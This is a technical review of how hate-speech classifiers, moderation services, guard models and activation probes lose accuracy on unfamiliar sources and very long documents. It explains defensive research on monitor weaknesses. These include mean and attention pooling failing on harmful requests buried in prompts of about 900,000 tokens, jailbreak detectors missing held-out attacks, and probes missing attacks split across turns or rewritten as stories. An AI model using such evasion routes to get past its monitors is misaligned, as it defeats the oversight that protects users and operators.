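Scores within a column are comparable because they come from the same test set. On each platform, classifiers trained elsewhere scored 7 to 25 points lower than the one trained on that platform. Comparing scores along a row can mislead. For example, the classifier trained on Facebook scored higher on Wikipedia (0.81) than on Facebook (0.78), but its Wikipedia score was still 16 points lower than that of the classifier trained on Wikipedia.

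PEACE averaged 0.87 on the home platform and 0.70 on other platforms. HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on messages from suspended Reddit communities, averaged 0.88 and 0.64 in the same tests, so PEACE did about six points better on other platforms and slightly worse on the home platform. All of these classifiers predate 2025 and are much smaller than current language models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

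### Text or definition?

Much of the loss in these experiments might come from definition shift rather than the text. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) lists the definitions behind datasets in several languages. An Urdu dataset counts profanity aimed at individuals, while a Spanish one requires that the speaker denigrate people for belonging to a group. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found no common understanding of the different kinds of toxic content. Individual labels can also be hard to defend. Jin and colleagues quote a tweet from the Waseem dataset that tells a contestant on an Australian cooking show that everyone else has fought hard too. The annotators labelled it sexist, but a classifier that sees only the tweet and doesn't flag it has arguably made no mistake.

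Jin and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately. Their classifier starts with only category names and a set of unlabelled posts. It collects words that occur in similar contexts to each name, assigns posts to the categories whose words they resemble most, and learns from the clearest cases. The word lists and the posts are separate inputs, so the researchers could replace one and keep the other. They treated the word list as the definition. They used two datasets, Waseem and SBIC, the second of which contains posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites.

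| Posts and word lists used | Waseem to SBIC: accuracy | Macro-F1 | SBIC to Waseem: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the source | 69.8 | 58.3 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Source posts, target word lists | 75.1 | 57.8 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| Both from the target | 81.4 | 76.6 | 96.6 | 96.2 |

When the classifier is trained on Waseem and tested on SBIC, the word lists account for 5.3 points of lost accuracy and the posts for 6.3. By macro-F1, the posts account for the entire loss, partly because the word "Asian" occurs only four times in the Waseem training data, so the classifier had almost nothing from which to learn that category. The posts also matter more in the other direction. But the classifier's task was to identify which group each post attacked, and the posts were already known to be hateful. A list of words associated with "Muslim" or "women" doesn't define what counts as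 hate, so the experiment shows that the text matters but doesn't really test the objection.

For *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024) collected tweets addressed to British members of parliament and to professional footballers. Annotators labelled all of them as positive, neutral, critical or abusive, using the same definitions. On tweets to politicians, a classifier trained on tweets to politicians had a macro-F1 of 0.682, and one trained on tweets to footballers had 0.576. On tweets to footballers, the classifier trained on footballers scored 0.654 and the one trained on politicians scored 0.560. Switching between politicians and footballers therefore lowered macro-F1 by about 0.10, although the platform and written definitions stayed the same. Changing the sex of the targets lowered it by at most 0.03.

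Even here, the labels may not be fully comparable. The crowd workers struggled with the first batch, so the researchers changed the annotation procedure before the second, and annotators agreed less often on tweets to footballers than on those to politicians. Abuse was also more common in randomly sampled tweets to politicians (about 12 to 13%) than in those to footballers (1 to 3%), which affects precision and therefore F1. The ten points are an estimate of the effect of the text, with some error from the differences in labelling and base rates. Losses of 30 points between Twitter datasets therefore probably have a further cause, such as differences in definitions or sampling.

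In almost all cases, adding 125 labelled tweets from the new group notably reduced the performance loss, and adding more than 500 usually brought little further improvement.

A clean test would apply one set of written rules to several document types, as the grammar corpora do, and give the same annotators all the types in mixed order. It would also need a classifier trained on each type, to show how hard that type is to classify, and annotators to relabel some of the target texts under the source's rules. Suppose a classifier trained on Wikipedia flags 26 of 100 tweets that a Twitter dataset labels sexist, and annotators who apply Wikipedia's rules consider 40 of the 100 toxic, including those 26. The classifier has then missed 14 tweets under those rules, and the other 60 apparent misses come from the difference in definition. None of the experiments above met all these conditions. They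 also compare short posts with other short posts (the average is 17 words in the Waseem dataset and 20 in SBIC), so even a clean version would not show how the classifiers perform on a novel or a long report.

### An audit of commercial moderation services

Most operators use a paid or free moderation service instead of training their own classifier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five such services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries, drawn mainly from four datasets. Civil Comments contains online comments averaging 48 words, and HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit posts. SBIC contains posts with implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen contains largely machine-written statements that demean groups without slurs.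 For each dataset, the researchers selected the categories from each service that best matched the dataset's labels and used the highest score among them.

Each cell in the table gives the AUC, the false positive rate and the miss rate, in that order.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.97 / 8% / 8% | 0.75 / 44% / 20% | 0.73 / 13% / 25% | 0.79 / 7% / 52% |
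| Google | 0.67 / 58% / 2% | 0.52 / 77% / 4% | 0.66 / 50% / 22% | 0.65 / 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 0.82 / 20% / 28% | 0.67 / 61% / 10% | 0.68 / 32% / 42% | 0.67 / 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 0.87 / 17% / 26% | 0.87 / 41% / 9% | 0.81 / 9% / 53% | 0.87 / 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 0.97 / 3% / 21% | 0.70 / 42% / 21% | 0.74 / 22% / 55% | 0.83 / 1% / 75% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of the dataset is hateful, and the auditors also report an accuracy of 70.3% on it, which would imply a miss rate of about 54%.

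The OpenAI row shows that error rates can vary widely even when AUC is stable. The service ranked texts equally well on three of the datasets, with an AUC of 0.87 on each, but its false positive rate was 6% on ToxiGen, 17% on Civil Comments and 41% on HateXplain. Perspective also ranked ToxiGen texts fairly well, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones because statements without slurs rarely scored high enough to be flagged. A separate threshold for each kind of text would have prevented many of these errors, but it would not have helped Google's service on HateXplain, where its AUC of 0.52 was barely better than guessing.

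The audit also provides a rough check on the dispute over definitions, because two of the auditors reread a sample of about 2,000 errors from HateXplain and ToxiGen using their own broad definition of hate speech. Depending on the service, they disagreed with the dataset's label or were unsure in 11 to 24% of the apparent false alarms and 19 to 30% of the apparent misses. Most of the errors were therefore also errors by the auditors' definition, although people with a narrower definition might have disputed more of them.

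Many of the real errors involved words for groups of people. When the auditors replaced a word for a majority group with "gay" and changed nothing else, the average hate score rose by 0.24. Depending on the service, plain descriptive statements made up 9% to 35% of the false alarms in the sample. These results suggest that the services may wrongly flag any type of document that discusses minorities in neutral terms.

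These results describe the services as they were in 2024. The name of OpenAI's current moderation model includes a September 2024 date, which is later than the last queries.

### Large language models as classifiers

An operator can also ask a large language model whether a text is hateful. The model has not been trained to classify any particular dataset, so each one is new to it unless its training text happened to include it. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, compared this approach with training on labelled examples. They combined 36 English datasets, about 650,000 examples, turned each dataset's labels into questions, and trained a small language model on the result. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of these datasets. The combined model averaged 70.3, models of the same kind each trained on a single dataset averaged 68.0, and GPT-5 mini,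 a small OpenAI model that they only prompted, averaged 55.3.

The prompted model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 75 on the five yes-or-no tasks, which test only whether a text is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynistic, against 78 for the combined model. On the five tasks that require a choice among several categories, such as hateful, offensive and normal, it averaged 48 against 64. Three of the datasets have tasks of both kinds, and on these GPT-5 mini trailed the combined model by about 6 points on the yes-or-no tasks and 13 on the others. Unfamiliar text is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. A model that has never seen a dataset's labels has to guess where the dataset's makers drew the line between "hateful" and "offensive". This result suggests that differing definitions matter more than unfamiliar text, at least for models that have already processed huge amounts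 of social media text.

On a yes-or-no task from the HatEval dataset, GPT-5 mini scored 66.8, while the model trained on HatEval's training data scored 55.7. Labelled data from the same source as the test set can evidently be a poor match for it.

The 17 tasks do not measure transfer for the combined model, because it had trained on other examples from the same nine datasets. Edman and colleagues also report substantial improvements on datasets outside the training mixture. *PersonaHate* (2026) also found evidence of transfer, using smaller classifiers trained on synthetic hate speech. The best of them had F1 scores above 70% on three of four datasets with different labelling schemes. Different definitions evidently don't always prevent transfer, perhaps because the crudest cases get the same label under most of them.

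Combining datasets often means merging their labels, which can hide differences in how the datasets define them. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) maps the labels of sixteen datasets to "hate" and "neutral", and for three of them counts merely offensive posts as hate. According to the paper, this may inflate the share of hateful posts that a classifier appears to find in datasets whose original category was broader.

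Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, instead separate reading the text from applying a definition of hate speech. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile to that group. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules learned from a dataset's labels, then turns the answers into a verdict. Models trained directly on the labels usually did better on their own dataset, but the checklist's performance fell less on other datasets, where it matched or beat those models with some training sets and language models. An operator with a different definition could retrain the tree on posts labelled under that definition without changing the questions. Retraining would not help with document types on which the language model answers the questions less accurately.

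## Tests of prompt classifiers on sources left out of training

Classifiers for chatbot traffic also do worse on data from new sources. Markov and colleagues report that when OpenAI built its moderation model, models trained on public datasets did badly on the company's live traffic. The public texts were mostly short, and many came from Wikipedia or Twitter. Customers usually sent OpenAI much longer texts, which often included worked examples for the language model to imitate.

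To measure the problem, they trained models on three sets of data and tested each on live traffic. The first set had about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third added a further 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered to catch more of the harmful texts. The maximum is 1, and random scoring would get about the proportion of texts that are harmful.

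| Category | Public data | Public data, adversarial training | Public, synthetic and live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from the live examples, since synthetic data alone raised the score for hate to 0.55 and the score for self-harm only to 0.09. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more familiar text from the effect of matching category definitions. Markov and colleagues attribute the earlier low scores to differences in both text and taxonomy, and the labels on the live examples followed OpenAI's own rules.

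The adversarial training in the third column needs no labels from the new source. A second component, the critic, learns to tell public texts from live ones using the main model's internal representations, and the main model learns representations that make this harder. In effect, this is meant to shrink the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. OpenAI used 100,000 unlabelled live texts for this training. It helped in every category when all the labelled data was public, but once labelled live examples were available, it helped only some categories and slightly hurt others.

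OpenAI's way of selecting live texts for labelling also helped. Annotators received some texts chosen at random, some that the current model scored highly, and some that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. OpenAI started with 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 live ones in each of three rounds. This method improved performance in every category more than random selection did.

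Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tested toxicity models on real user queries to an open-source chatbot. Models trained on existing toxicity datasets, most of which come from social media, performed poorly on them. Later scores on the same benchmark roughly show how much training on chatbot queries helps. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, report an F1 score of 61.4 out of 100 for OpenAI's moderation service and 82.2 for a model that Lin and colleagues trained on ToxicChat. OpenAI's service isn't purely a social media classifier, and its categories differ from ToxicChat's, so the difference in training texts may explain only part of the 21-point gap.

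### Leaving out one source at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much ordinary tests overestimate a classifier's performance on new sources. Fomin used 18 public datasets, merging one tiny dataset with a similar one to leave 17 sources. They contain about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts worded to bypass a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a software agent reads). The harmless texts are mostly chat requests, plus 10,000 office emails from the energy company Enron.

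The classifiers were linear probes that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

The ordinary test was five-fold cross-validation. It shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, until each part has been the test set once. Every source therefore appears in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the texts by source instead:

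1. Remove one source, such as the Enron emails, from the data.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16 sources.
3. Run this probe on the removed source and record its scores.
4. Put the source back, remove the next one, and repeat until each source has been left out once.
5. Calculate the accuracy on each source, and one AUC over all the recorded scores.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on held-out sources | Gap in points |
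|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that a harmless text outscored a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. Some of this increase may come from combining the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. A more complex classifier did not help on Llama, where a small neural network trained on the same activations had an AUC of 0.841 on held-out sources.

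Six sources came with their own test sets, so for each one Fomin could compare the accuracy of a Llama probe trained on part of that source with the accuracy of a probe trained without it. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each source, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of a real difference.

| Source | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap in points |
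|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron row comes closest to testing a change of document type. All the Enron emails are harmless, so any that the probe flagged were false positives. It flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. The four other harmless sources were all chat requests or instructions, and their false positive rates were between 0.4% and 7.6% when each was left out of training. The Enron rate probably rose because most of the emails left in the training data contained planted instructions, so the probe may have learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of an attack.

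The results also varied between language models. On a source of agent logs with planted instructions, the probe trained without that source caught 98.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B, although the probes on both models had an AUC of at least 0.996 in cross-validation.

A held-out-source test can still be too easy if a similar source remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests and produce similar activations. Fomin's probes caught 71.1% of these requests when one of the two datasets was left out of training at a time, and 44.6% when both were left out.

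### Recognising the source instead of the harm

Six of the 17 sources contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe can label texts from these eleven sources correctly by recognising the source, without detecting any harm. The source can be easy to recognise, since all the Mosscap texts, for example, come with the same system prompt telling the model to protect a password.

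To check how recognisable the sources were, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. This classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept. With the raw activations instead, the accuracy was 89.1%.

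Fomin then looked for features that help the probe only because of one source. Let *w* be the weight the probe gives a feature when trained on all sources, and *w*₋ᵢ the weight when source *i* is left out. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio *w*₋ᵢ / *w* across all sources.

Suppose a probe trained on three sources gives a feature a weight of 2.0. Retraining without the first, second or third source changes the weight to 1.9, 1.8 or 0.3. Dividing these by 2.0 gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15, and the retention is the lowest ratio, 0.15. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, so this one qualifies. If the weight had never fallen below 1.7, the retention would be at least 0.85 and the feature would count as stable.

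Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The Llama count rises from 7 at a cutoff of 0.3 to 28 at a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious texts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good indicators to anyone who checked only that ratio.

A feature can have low retention even if it detects a real attack. If one source supplies nearly all the examples of that attack, the feature will lose most of its weight when the source is left out. Fomin traces six of the 14 shortcuts to Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the attempts to extract a password, so a few of those six could be detecting real attacks. Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 point, since other features carry much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the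 gap.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in held-out-source accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Removing the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training against a source classifier | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless texts | 0.0 |
| Giving smaller sources somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
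| Giving all sources equal weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |

The last remedy removes directions, which are weighted combinations of activations, and so erases the information they carry. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the loss came from removing those particular directions. The effect also varied widely by source. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a collection of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 points on the agent logs. The information that identifies a source apparently overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, although Fomin does not call this proof.

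OpenAI got more from adversarial training, perhaps because its critic had 100,000 unlabelled texts from the traffic the model would run on. Fomin's probes, by design, had no texts from the held-out source. Most operators can collect unlabelled examples of a new document type before using a classifier on it, so their position is closer to OpenAI's.

### Are single-class sources to blame?

The gap might be an artefact of the benchmark, because so many of its sources contain only one class. A company's real traffic does not come from sources that are wholly malicious or wholly harmless, so a classifier trained on that traffic could not infer the label from the source.

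Fomin also found the gap on sources that contain both classes. Fomin excluded one of these six sources because it is 95% malicious. On the other five, the gap averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. Single-class sources can even make the overall gap look smaller, because the probes were almost always right on some of the harmless chat sources, whether or not those sources were in the training data. About 10% of the texts, all of them harmless, have exact duplicates in other sources, which makes the held-out test slightly easier than it should be.

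This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but a mixed source can have giveaways too, for example if its author wrote all the malicious texts from a few templates. The sources also differ in what they count as malicious. Fomin lists political bias among the targets of the Deepset dataset, and few other collections would include it. Nobody relabelled the texts under a single set of rules, so an unknown part of the gap comes from these differences in definition.

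Fomin checked how much the choice of threshold mattered. The probes flagged texts that scored at least 0.5, but the best threshold for a held-out source ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. On Deepset, F1 was 8 points lower at 0.5 than at the best threshold. On Jayavibhav, where accuracy fell by 25 points, the difference was less than one point, so a better threshold would hardly have helped.

### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

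Guard models also lose accuracy on prompts from datasets they weren't trained on. Islam and colleagues built a guard model called Arbiter, which generates one argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares them before giving a verdict. They trained one version on each of three prompt datasets and tested every version on all three. The table gives F1 scores for the unsafe class, with the training data in the rows. It also includes the large version of LEG, a guard model that is smaller than Arbiter and has no reasoning step.

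| Guard model and training data | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, AEGIS 2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| Arbiter, WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| Arbiter, ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| LEG, AEGIS 2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| LEG, WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| LEG, ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |
| GuardReasoner 8B, mixture including all three | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |

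In each column, the Arbiter versions trained on other data scored 5 to 16 points lower than the version trained on that column's dataset. For LEG, the difference was 6 to 20 points. All three datasets consist mostly of single chat prompts, so scores dropped without any large change of document type.

Conflicting labels may explain some of these results. GuardReasoner trained on a mixture that included ToxicChat, yet on ToxicChat it scored only three points higher than the Arbiter version trained on AEGIS 2.0 alone. If the datasets define "unsafe" differently, a model trained on a mixture learns a compromise between their labels.

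Reasoning helped on some unfamiliar datasets but not on others. When trained on ToxicChat and tested on AEGIS 2.0, Arbiter scored 80.1, and the same language model trained without reasoning scored 73.7. When trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, Arbiter scored 68.8, and the model without reasoning scored 71.9.

Fomin compared the Llama probe with existing guard models and found that each tended to do well on the kind of text it was built for. When the probe's threshold was set to match Llama Guard's 3% false positive rate, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests and the held-out-source probe caught 63.9%. The probe did better on jailbreaks, catching 55.6% compared with Llama Guard's 28.9%. A detector from the company ProtectAI caught none of the plain harmful requests. It was built to find prompt injections, which plain requests don't contain, so more varied training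 text would not change that result.

Simpler classifiers can do even worse. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained word- and character-frequency classifiers on four sources of jailbreak data and tested them on five others. When all nine sources appeared in both training and test data, the best of these classifiers matched a fine-tuned language model. On the five held-out sources, every one of these classifiers had an F1 score below 0.43.

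About 97% of the texts in that test were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.98. The low scores therefore come almost entirely from missed attacks. Majhi and colleagues found that 72% of the attacks were confidently labeled harmless, because the classifiers gave almost no weight to words absent from the training sources. If a system used a smaller classifier first and sent only uncertain cases to a larger model, these attacks would never reach the larger model. When Majhi and colleagues built such a system, sending about 20% of the texts from the held-out sources to the larger model raised the F1 score only from 0.435 to 0.573.

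Accuracy can also fall sharply on newly written prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on published prompts and 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones, though the new prompts were also of a different kind.

### Probes that read the answer to a question

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, looked for a better way to use probes on unfamiliar sources. They report that *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data could rely on trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions, and then fail on other data.

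In this method, the system follows the user's message with a short instruction asking the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction so that it does not affect the chatbot's answer.

They tested the idea on 13 benchmarks, again leaving out one at a time. Nine of these contained malicious texts, which they ranked against a shared pool of harmless ones. The table gives averages over the nine. The last two columns show the share of malicious texts that the probe caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

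| Language model | AUC, no instruction | AUC, with instruction | Caught, no instruction | Caught, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

The instruction helped on average with all three models, though only slightly with Qwen. Even so, probes with an AUC of about 0.95 missed between half and two thirds of the malicious texts at this threshold. The most extreme case was Mosscap on Qwen, where the probe with the instruction had an AUC of 0.90 but caught only 0.5% of the malicious texts, because nearly all of them scored below the top 1% of harmless texts.

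Looking only at AUC would also have led to the wrong choice of instruction. An instruction to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, raised the AUC on Llama by 3.6 points, almost as much as the 3.8 points from naming the real classes. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the "A" and "B" instruction lowered the probe's detection rate by 8.4 percentage points compared with no instruction, while naming the real classes raised it by 19.6 points.

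David and Fomin caution that their benchmarks all resemble chat messages and that any benefit on other formats is conjecture. The 13 benchmarks are the 17 sources from Fomin's earlier experiment, minus the Enron emails and the three sources that had instructions planted in emails, code, tables or tool outputs. The high AUCs therefore don't show that probes now work better on those document types.

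## Harmful passages inside long documents

Most of the texts in these experiments were short, so the harmful part usually made up much of each text. In a long document, the harmful part may be one paragraph among thousands. A classifier can give that paragraph a high harm score and still label the document harmless, depending on how it combines the scores of the parts.

### From many scores to one

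A probe can score every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A classifier that accepts only short inputs can score a long text one passage at a time. Pooling combines these scores into one score for the whole document.

The simplest method is to average the token scores. Suppose a probe gives every token in a harmful request a score of +5 and every other token −1, and flags texts with a mean above zero. The request has 40 tokens. In a message of 100 tokens, the mean is (40 × 5 − 60) / 100 = 1.4, so the probe flags the message. In a file with 900,000 other tokens, the mean is (200 − 900,000) / 900,040 ≈ −0.9997, compared with −1 without the request. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because the means of real harmless documents differ from one another by far more than 0.0003.

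Taking the maximum passage score avoids this problem. It amounts to flagging a document if any passage is flagged. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses this rule on peer-review comments. It divides long comments into overlapping 510-token windows and labels a comment toxic if the classifier labels any window toxic.

Each additional passage a classifier checks is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless document of 1,000 passages is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice the errors are not independent, since a crime novel may contain dozens of passages that look like threats while a cookbook contains none. Fewer than 63% of harmless documents of this length would then have a false alarm, though nearly all crime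 novels might.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss many more harmful passages. A 1% false-alarm rate for whole documents requires a rate of about 0.001% for passages, still assuming independence. If the scores are normally distributed, the threshold rises from 3.09 to 4.26 standard deviations above the harmless average. A classifier that missed 10% of harmful passages at the old threshold would miss about 46% at the new one.

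Another method treats the passage scores as probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and uses the formula 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)… to calculate the chance that at least one passage qualifies. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) uses this formula to select research papers. Small errors also add up under this formula, so a thousand passages with a probability of 1% each give the document a probability above 99.99%. The pipeline can reduce this effect by including only the highest-scoring passages.

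Some probes, including Fomin's, read only the last token instead of pooling, because the language model has processed the whole text by then. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), probes that read the last token had an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 for the mean. No text in that test was longer than 512 tokens, so the choice matters even for short texts. The test doesn't show whether the last token still carries enough information about a short passage hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

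Operators who use commercial services often can't choose the pooling method, or even tell how much of a text the service scores. According to *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), Perspective accepted up to 20 kilobytes of text and returned one score for all of it, with optional scores for individual sentences. But Hartmann and colleagues found that the overall score reflected only the opening of the text.

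### Probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared pooling methods for probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, which can closely resemble legitimate security work.

The training data consisted of short attacks, short harmless prompts and some conversations. It contained no long prompts and none of the jailbreaks used in testing. The researchers also set the thresholds using only short prompts, and they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate.

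They built the long test prompts from short requests:

1. Take a harmless coding request from user traffic, or a harmful cyber request.
2. Have Gemini name GitHub code repositories related to the request, and keep those with permissive licences.
3. Fill the prompt with this code almost to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
4. Put the request before or after the code. Some attacks instead appeared just before the last repository.

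In the formulas below, *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens, and *a*ⱼ is a positive weight that the probe computes from the token's activations. For the mean probe, *s*ⱼ is a weighted sum of the raw activations. The other probes first pass the activations through a small neural network.

| Probe | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | Σ *s*ⱼ / *n* |
| Attention | Σ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ |
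| Maximum | the largest *s*ⱼ |
| Rolling window | the largest value of Σ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ over any 10 consecutive tokens |

The attention and maximum probes have several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and add up the results. The rolling-window probe also has several heads.

An attention probe can give more weight to suspicious tokens, but a weight large enough for short prompts may be too small for long ones. In the example above, suppose each of the 40 harmful tokens has about 1,100 times the weight of an ordinary token. With 960 ordinary tokens, the harmful ones have 98% of the total weight, and the prompt scores 4.9. With 900,000, they have less than 5%, and the score is −0.7. Training on short prompts does little to increase the weight the probe gives to harmful tokens.

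A maximum probe would score the example at +5 at any length. But the highest score among harmless tokens tends to rise with document length. The highest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 900,000 is about 4.8 above. The rolling window is a compromise. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the effect of one odd token, and a harmful request of 40 tokens still fills a whole window.

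The table gives the main results. The last two rows are language models that the researchers prompted to classify the text.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
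| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic. The attention probe missed almost 88% of them but flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the problem. The problem was also hard to see in the overall test error, which weights false alarms heavily. The attention probe's overall error was 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-window probe, which missed only 3.03% of long attacks. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the rolling-window probe would have missed seven.

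The maximum probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, partly because its threshold was too low for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also ran the comparison with much less weight on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. The same kind of probe then flagged 23.40% of the long harmless prompts and missed 0.87% of the long attacks, but it missed 18.33% of the short attacks. A separate threshold for long prompts could therefore help this probe, although the new weighting may also have selected a different training run. The mean probe missed all the long attacks under the new weighting.

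An automated search over probe designs started from an attention probe and also arrived at designs based on the maximum. The best of these missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. These figures come from a less independent test, because the search used some long prompts to compare candidates.

Even with better pooling, the rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories or other narratives.

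### Training on long prompts

Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not all fit in the accelerator chips' memory, so the researchers had to move them in and out during training. The rolling-window probe nearly matched this result without any long training data.

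Attention pooling can do worse than mean pooling, even when the probe is trained on similar data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a learned attention probe consistently did worse than a mean probe when one class was much rarer than the other in training. In one set of tests, the gap was smallest on short answers and much larger on long ones. The paper attributes this to the probe having few examples of the rare class from which to learn which tokens to weight. Balancing the classes reduced the gap on long answers but didn't close it.

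### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

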